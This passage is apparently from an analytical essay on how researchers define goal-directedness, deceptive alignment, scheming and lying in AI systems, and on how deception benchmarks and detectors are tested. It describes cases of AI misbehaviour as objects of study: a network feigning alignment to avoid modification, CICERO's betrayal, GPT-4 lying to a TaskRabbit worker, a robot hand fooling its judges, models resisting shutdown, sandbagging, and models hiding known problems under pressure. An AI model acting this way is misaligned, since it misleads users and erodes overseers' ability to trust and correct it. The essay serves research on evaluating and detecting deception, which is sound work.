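An older method would give a different score if we counted the cheese as worth twice as much, although this doesn't change what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues changed the construction to remove this fault. They also prove that a system scores zero for anything it can't influence. In Werndl's terms their definition is condition-justified, since they chose it to meet requirements they had reasons to accept, and no argument about AI risk depends on it yet.

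The measure handles Filan's two cases rather well, although the paper doesn't discuss them. The highest possible score for one decision is the logarithm of the number of options. If we treat the bottle cap as having only one option, its score is ln 1 = 0, and we need no special clause to exclude it. A theorem about intermediate causes covers the liver. If a decision affects a target only through some other variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. So if the liver affects the bank balance only through health, it must score at least as high for health as for money. This is close to the notion of mediation that Filan's reader had asked for.

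The score has serious limits. It depends on which variables we choose. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against its own text would not be very insightful. Calculating the score also requires running policies in the environment, which rules out Filan's original plan of checking a program before anyone runs it. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a grid of 40 squares, and they warn that larger problems may be intractable.

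The score can also change when the environment does. In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the agent's behaviour equally well, and their predictions differ only after a change such as moving the coin. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test based on how a system's behaviour changes under such interventions. MacDermott and colleagues think this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, but they note that Kenton's method sorts systems only into agents and non-agents. The method also requires someone to label every variable by hand first, either as object-level (an ordinary variable of the model, such as the mouse's movement) or as a mechanism, which governs how an object-level variable behaves.

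### Whether trained networks search

The 2019 definition is still the one to use if we want to know what training puts inside a network. Hubinger guessed in 2021 that most systems of the time did not search in his sense. For example, he thought OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was probably a collection of rules of thumb that training had selected because they helped it win. He stressed that he was guessing, because nobody could look inside the systems well enough to check. Those systems are now old, so his guess tells us little about today's.

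*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search is less likely than Hubinger supposed. A short search program can replace a long policy when computation is unlimited, but a network has a fixed amount, and any it uses for searching is unavailable for running a better policy directly. The post claims that gradient descent does not favour short programs nearly strongly enough to offset this. The disagreement is about whether training rewards brevity more than it rewards saving computation, which researchers can investigate by experiment. The argument applies only to search, and the post accepts that training may well select for control.

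A language model that writes out several plans, compares them and picks one is searching, but it does so partly in its text rather than inside the network, and the standard it uses to compare them may not be explicitly represented anywhere. Whether this counts as *internal* search depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, which the 2019 definition does not specify.

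## What counts as deception by an AI system

The agent that learned to look for red things in a maze fails visibly once the doors change colour. Hubinger and colleagues worried more about a mesa-optimizer (a trained network that runs a search guided by its own objective) that behaves well in training because it predicts that its trainers would otherwise modify it. They called this *deceptive alignment*. Other researchers now use "deception" for more ordinary behaviour, including flattery, bluffing in poker and repeating misconceptions. Critics reply that even some of the best-known laboratory examples shouldn't be called deception.

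### What each definition is for

The concept of deceptive alignment supports an argument about testing:

1. The network has a goal that differs from the one its trainers intend.
2. It performs well on the trainers' objective because it expects them to modify it if it doesn't.
3. Once it believes that misbehaving will no longer lead to modification, it has no reason to go on performing well.

If so, good results in training are weak evidence of what the network will do later. Hubinger and colleagues add that the network might manipulate its programmers, since they could shut it down or decide not to deploy it. The second step requires a network that has expectations about its own training and acts on them, so the argument doesn't apply to one that misleads people by accident.

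*Scheming* is a broader word for the same kind of worry. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) quote the usual definition, "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", and find up to four claims in it: that the system has goals people would not want, pursues them without being told to, hides them because it knows people would object, and knows that it is an AI system whose training it can influence.

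Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) wrote *AI Deception* to show that existing systems already mislead people and that governments should regulate them. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they deliberately don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. Their clearest example is CICERO, Meta's program for the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. CICERO agreed to the invasion before it made the promise, so this wasn't an honest promise that it later abandoned. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), narrows the definition by requiring that the outcome benefit the system itself.

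F. R. Ward and colleagues gave a more formal account in "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023). *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates its conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

The definition is meant to let people test for deception without looking inside a system, and to distinguish it from unintentional misleading. On this reading, accepting a claim means acting as though it were true.

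Suppose a poker program with a weak hand makes a large bet and its opponent folds. Let φ be the claim that the program has a strong hand. We can test for intention by asking whether the program would make the same bet against someone who never folds. If it wouldn't, it was betting to make the opponent fold. The opponent believes φ, which is false. The program does not act as though φ were true, because it would fold if the opponent raised, whereas it would stay in with a strong hand. So all three conditions hold.

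The second condition is more doubtful than it looks, though. Suppose a player bets the size of the pot, and a third of such bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins twice the pot a third of the time and otherwise loses an amount equal to the pot, so calling and folding are equally good on average. An opponent who knows this and folds believes nothing false.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying, a narrower concept than deception. By their definition, a model lies if it makes a statement that contradicts its own belief, intending the receiver to accept the statement as true. To find out what a model believes, they ask it a neutral question three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and check that the answers agree. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing to the press for a client, and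 compare its statement with its belief. They don't check for intent in each answer, because they tried to write scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly deceive somebody.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to detect models that set out to mislead their developers. They define *strategic deception* as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. The word "attempting" separates this from Park's definition. In their examples, a stick insect's shape misleads predators, a threatened opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs. Only the poker player deceives strategically, because the bluff depends on what the opponent will think. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play is harder to classify. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't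 believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

### Substitutes for belief in tests

Researchers who score thousands of answers need a criterion that is easier to check than belief or intention. *DecepEval* (2026) puts the relevant facts in the prompt. For example, if a tool has reported that a file doesn't exist and the agent claims to have downloaded it, the answer counts as deceptive. Researchers then don't need to establish what the agent believed, provided it took in the report. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK does the same in one of its six kinds of scenario, and in another it asks the model to write disinformation.

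*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares the move an agent announces in a game with the move it makes next. Even when the agents had no permission to lie, 44% of their announcements didn't match their next move. Unlike the record of CICERO's messages, though, a mismatch alone can't show whether the agent lied or changed its plan.

In *Lying to Win* (2026), a model is told to secretly pick an object from a list. The experimenters then copy the conversation several times and ask each copy about a different object. If the copies deny every object on the list, *Lying to Win* counts this as deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, criticizes a similar experiment for assuming that the model had made a choice. Suppose we tell a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "done", and then ask for the number. If we repeat this game with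 randomness only in the final answer, the model is in the same state each time we ask. It may still name different numbers, so it can't have fixed a different one in each game beforehand. Similarly, a model that denies every object has contradicted itself, but it may not have lied about its choice, because it may never have made one.

Developers have adopted some of these measures. Smith and colleagues report that xAI's 2025 risk framework uses MASK. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The measure covers only the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It does not require anyone to form a false belief, since a model can think about its grader and then answer honestly. OpenAI revised the section's naming and substance six days after publishing the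 card.

### Six hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions to disputed cases. Park and colleagues discuss the bluff, the flattery and the robot hand, and Smith and colleagues discuss the bluff, the flattery and role-play. Most of the other entries come from applying the definitions' wording.

| Case | Park and colleagues | Ward's conditions | MASK | Strategic deception (Smith and colleagues) |
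|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff at poker | Yes | Yes, if the opponent believes it | No, a bet is not a statement | Yes |
| True but misleading statement | Yes, if systematic | Yes, if intended | No | Yes, if intended |
| Falsehood the model does not represent as false | Yes, if systematic | Not if the model believes it | No | No |
| Role-play on request | Only if it misleads somebody | Only if it misleads somebody | Meant to be left out if obvious | Unclear |
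| Flattery | Yes | Only if intended, and the model doesn't believe it | Only if it contradicts the model's belief | Outside the scope |
| Robot hand that seems to grasp | Yes | Depends on what counts as intention | No | Probably not |

None of the six is deceptive alignment or scheming as it stands. The poker program, for instance, pursues exactly the goal its designers chose.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of the second case. A user asked GPT-5.5 for proof that an office approval system had no defects, although the team had only three working days, 20 test accounts and 50 test records. Without pressure, the model answered that such tests could not prove this. Under pressure, it defined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the scope of the tests, and concluded that the system qualified. The conclusion may be true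 by that definition, but a reader could easily mistake it for the proof the user wanted. GPT-5.5 kept the claim by redefining its terms, as the pupil Delta did with "polyhedron".

For the third case, Park and colleagues use the misconception that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, which language models repeat because they imitate human text. Ward's third condition requires only that the system not believe the claim, so a model with no view either way can meet it. Whether repeating the claim counts as deception then depends on the model's intention.

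Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human judges approved. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. Park and colleagues count this as deception, although they say the system was not explicitly aware of the judges. To apply Ward's conditions, we have to decide whether a system intends to cause approval just because training selected it for getting approval.

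### When "no intent" is a good reason

The three questions about a revised definition help separate useful exclusions from evasive ones, and MASK's exclusion of honest mistakes does well on all three. Developers had used tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, but a model can score higher on these just by knowing more. Ren and colleagues compared models' statements with their beliefs rather than with the facts. Across 27 models, they found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). They still explain honest mistakes, as false beliefs sincerely reported.

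The exclusion of omissions and misleading truths is different because no argument had failed on account of them. Ren and colleagues simply limited the benchmark to explicit falsehoods, much as Beta retreated to convex polyhedra. This is reasonable as long as nobody takes a good score to mean that a model doesn't mislead people. Many other benchmarks have the same gap. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

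Smith and colleagues leave out flattery because developers can measure how often a model flatters people and train it to stop. Intent matters because this method may fail with a model that deceives strategically and understands that it is being tested. Such a model might try to defeat the measurement. Smith and colleagues add that flattery can still do harm, for instance by encouraging delusions in vulnerable users.

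It can be hard to tell from a model's output whether the exclusion applies, because the same false statement can have different causes. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that falsely claims there is strong clinical evidence for an anxiety supplement. The claim is strategic if the model is trying to keep the user engaged, but not if the model lacks the facts or agrees with the user because training rewarded agreement.

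Lack of intent is a good reason to set the robot hand aside when assessing some claims, but not others. The hand is a counterexample to the claim that human approval shows that a robot has done its task, whether or not it intended anything. Dismissing it for lack of intent would be what Lakatos calls monster-barring, and the claim would still be false. But the hand is no evidence that a system may behave well until its tests are over, because nothing suggests that the hand was waiting for its tests to end.

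A purely behavioural criterion has its own counterexample. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. One time in four it trades and doesn't admit it, though nothing in the system selects the false report for its effect on anyone. The coin tosses probably don't meet Park's definition, since they aren't aimed at any outcome, but a test that scores only the result would count them as deception. Shkolnikov considers Park's definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining mechanisms.

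He proposes comparing two falsehoods. Denying a trade that took place protects the model's gains, while admitting to one that never happened brings no advantage. If a model states falsehoods only when they are useful to it, this is evidence that their usefulness affects its choice. The condition about intent is useful here because it identifies a difference we can test.

### A deception rate that depends on the criterion

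Liu and colleagues tested seven language models on two kinds of engineering task. In the first, the user asks for something impossible, and an answer counts as deceptive only if the model recognizes this and still presents the request as achievable. In the second, the user openly asks for help misleading others, for example by reporting a failed software deployment as a success. An answer that helps counts as deceptive, even if it includes a warning.

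| Model | Hides a problem it has recognized | Helps a user mislead others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.33% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.50% | 44.17% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.83% | 56.67% |
| All seven models | 49.88% | 64.29% |

Without added rewards or pressure, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same deception rate by the first criterion, but their rates differ by 44 points by the second. The tasks differ as well as the criteria, so the gap isn't due to the definition alone. But anyone who wants a single deception rate for GPT-5.5 has to decide whether helping someone else deceive counts. Shkolnikov attributes the deceptive aim in such a case to the user, unless the model itself chooses to mislead for the effect it expects.

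Dropping the requirement that the model recognize the problem adds the 2.02% of answers in which a model missed it, which raises the overall rate for the first kind of task only from 49.88% to 51.90%. The requirement matters little here because the models nearly always noticed the problem, or at least wrote that they had. The evidence is reasoning that the models wrote on request, and *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warns that what a model reports about its beliefs doesn't directly establish an internal belief. The automatic judge was also one of the seven models, though it agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 answers.

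MASK gives a clearer example, since the same set of answers produces very different figures depending on whether honesty means not lying or stating what one believes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, so its honesty score is 73.4%. Yet none of the models that Ren and colleagues compared was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The figures differ because the score counts evasive answers, and answers from models with no consistent belief, as not lying.

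### Whether researchers have stretched the terms

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that many claims about AI deception and scheming go beyond the evidence. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as proof of language. Herbert Terrace then analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. None of the researchers had specified in advance what would count as language or which other explanations they needed to rule out.

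Some of Summerfield and colleagues' examples of similar mistakes are convincing. In one study of *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that models follow instructions, which was not in doubt. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves. In other studies, researchers told a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it sometimes didn't shut down. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another was better, might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed.

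This is a complaint about concept-stretching, and the chess example is close to what Currie called merely vexatious stretching. They would reserve "deception" for cases where an agent misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. We need this condition to tell a deceptive answer from a mistaken one, so it isn't a way to dismiss awkward results. They also say that scheming is possible in principle and that they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

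One reply is that a single case is enough to show that something can happen, much as Gamma argued about counterexamples. Summerfield and colleagues answer that without repetition we can't tell a tendency from an accident. These positions are compatible, because one clear case refutes the claim that models never deceive without instructions but doesn't show how often they do. But the case has to be clear. In a famous example, GPT-4 told a worker on the site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that he would solve a test designed to keep out robots. Park and colleagues stress that nobody suggested lying, while Summerfield and colleagues stress that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, and that the full transcript isn't public.

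Others say that a catastrophic risk justifies a lower standard of evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes shouldn't affect how we judge the evidence. That seems right, but it is compatible with taking precautions on weak evidence, as long as nobody describes it as strong.

The hardest objection is that following instructions shouldn't rule out scheming, since a system could scheme because someone told it to. Summerfield and colleagues answer that such a system would be much less worrying than one that forms harmful goals by itself, and that the word "scheming" would be unwarranted. This definition suits the argument about deceptive alignment, which depends on a goal that the trainers did not intend. It doesn't suit Park and colleagues' argument about harm, because a person defrauded by a chatbot loses the same money whoever gave the order. Park and colleagues also answer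 the objection that language models only play roles. They argue that if models sometimes adopt deceptive roles unexpectedly, people still need to watch for it.

The criticism about missing controls is weaker now than it was in 2025. *DecepEval* runs each task with and without the condition that might induce deception. Liu and colleagues compare neutral, reward and pressure versions of each task. Pressure raised GPT-5.5's rate of hiding recognized problems from 2.5% to 55%. These comparisons show what increases deceptive answers, but they don't by themselves show that a model privately knows the facts.

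### Why detectors are hard to test

To test a deception detector, we need examples that we can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that we don't have enough, for three reasons. A misleading answer may be a learned reflex, like an opossum playing dead. The model may also be playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether anyone has breached a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as though writing fiction. Ren and colleagues tried to leave out obvious role-play, but MASK would still score this answer as a lie. If the model was writing fiction, it was not deceiving anyone, just as an actor does not deceive the audience by speaking false lines.

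In another case, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, but not when the prompt instead asked it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, so that "I am Qwen" was sincere. A third model, Gemma 3, gave a wrong answer to a user who claimed to be building a weapon, then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to deceive the user.

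Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems, including detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. This avoids the difficulty of establishing intent, but we still have to know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took this approach in *Did you lie?*, defining lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. They looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and for most of them found limited evidence that the models believed their trained claims were false. If a detector finds no lie in such a model, we can't tell whether the detector failed or there was no lie to find.

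They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the belief. One had learned to assume that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when the user asked. The translation is good evidence of belief because the model relied on the assumption in a task where nobody had asked about gender.

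Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, three of which use a model's internal activations or the probabilities of its answers. When a prompt had told the model to lie, these three had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 trained models, they scored only 0.50 to 0.65. The fourth detector, which reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning shows the belief. The researchers acknowledge a circularity, since to prove that a test model is lying, someone must already have detected the lie in some other setting.

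The requirement of belief was introduced because a detector's score turned out not to establish that it could detect lies. The requirement also explains why some models are excluded, since they are either sincere or merely conditioned. It has not yet led to a reliable detector. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that it has no hidden goal. They think detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among several. For auditing, a detector only has to help people find harmful behaviour, whether or not the model believed what it said.
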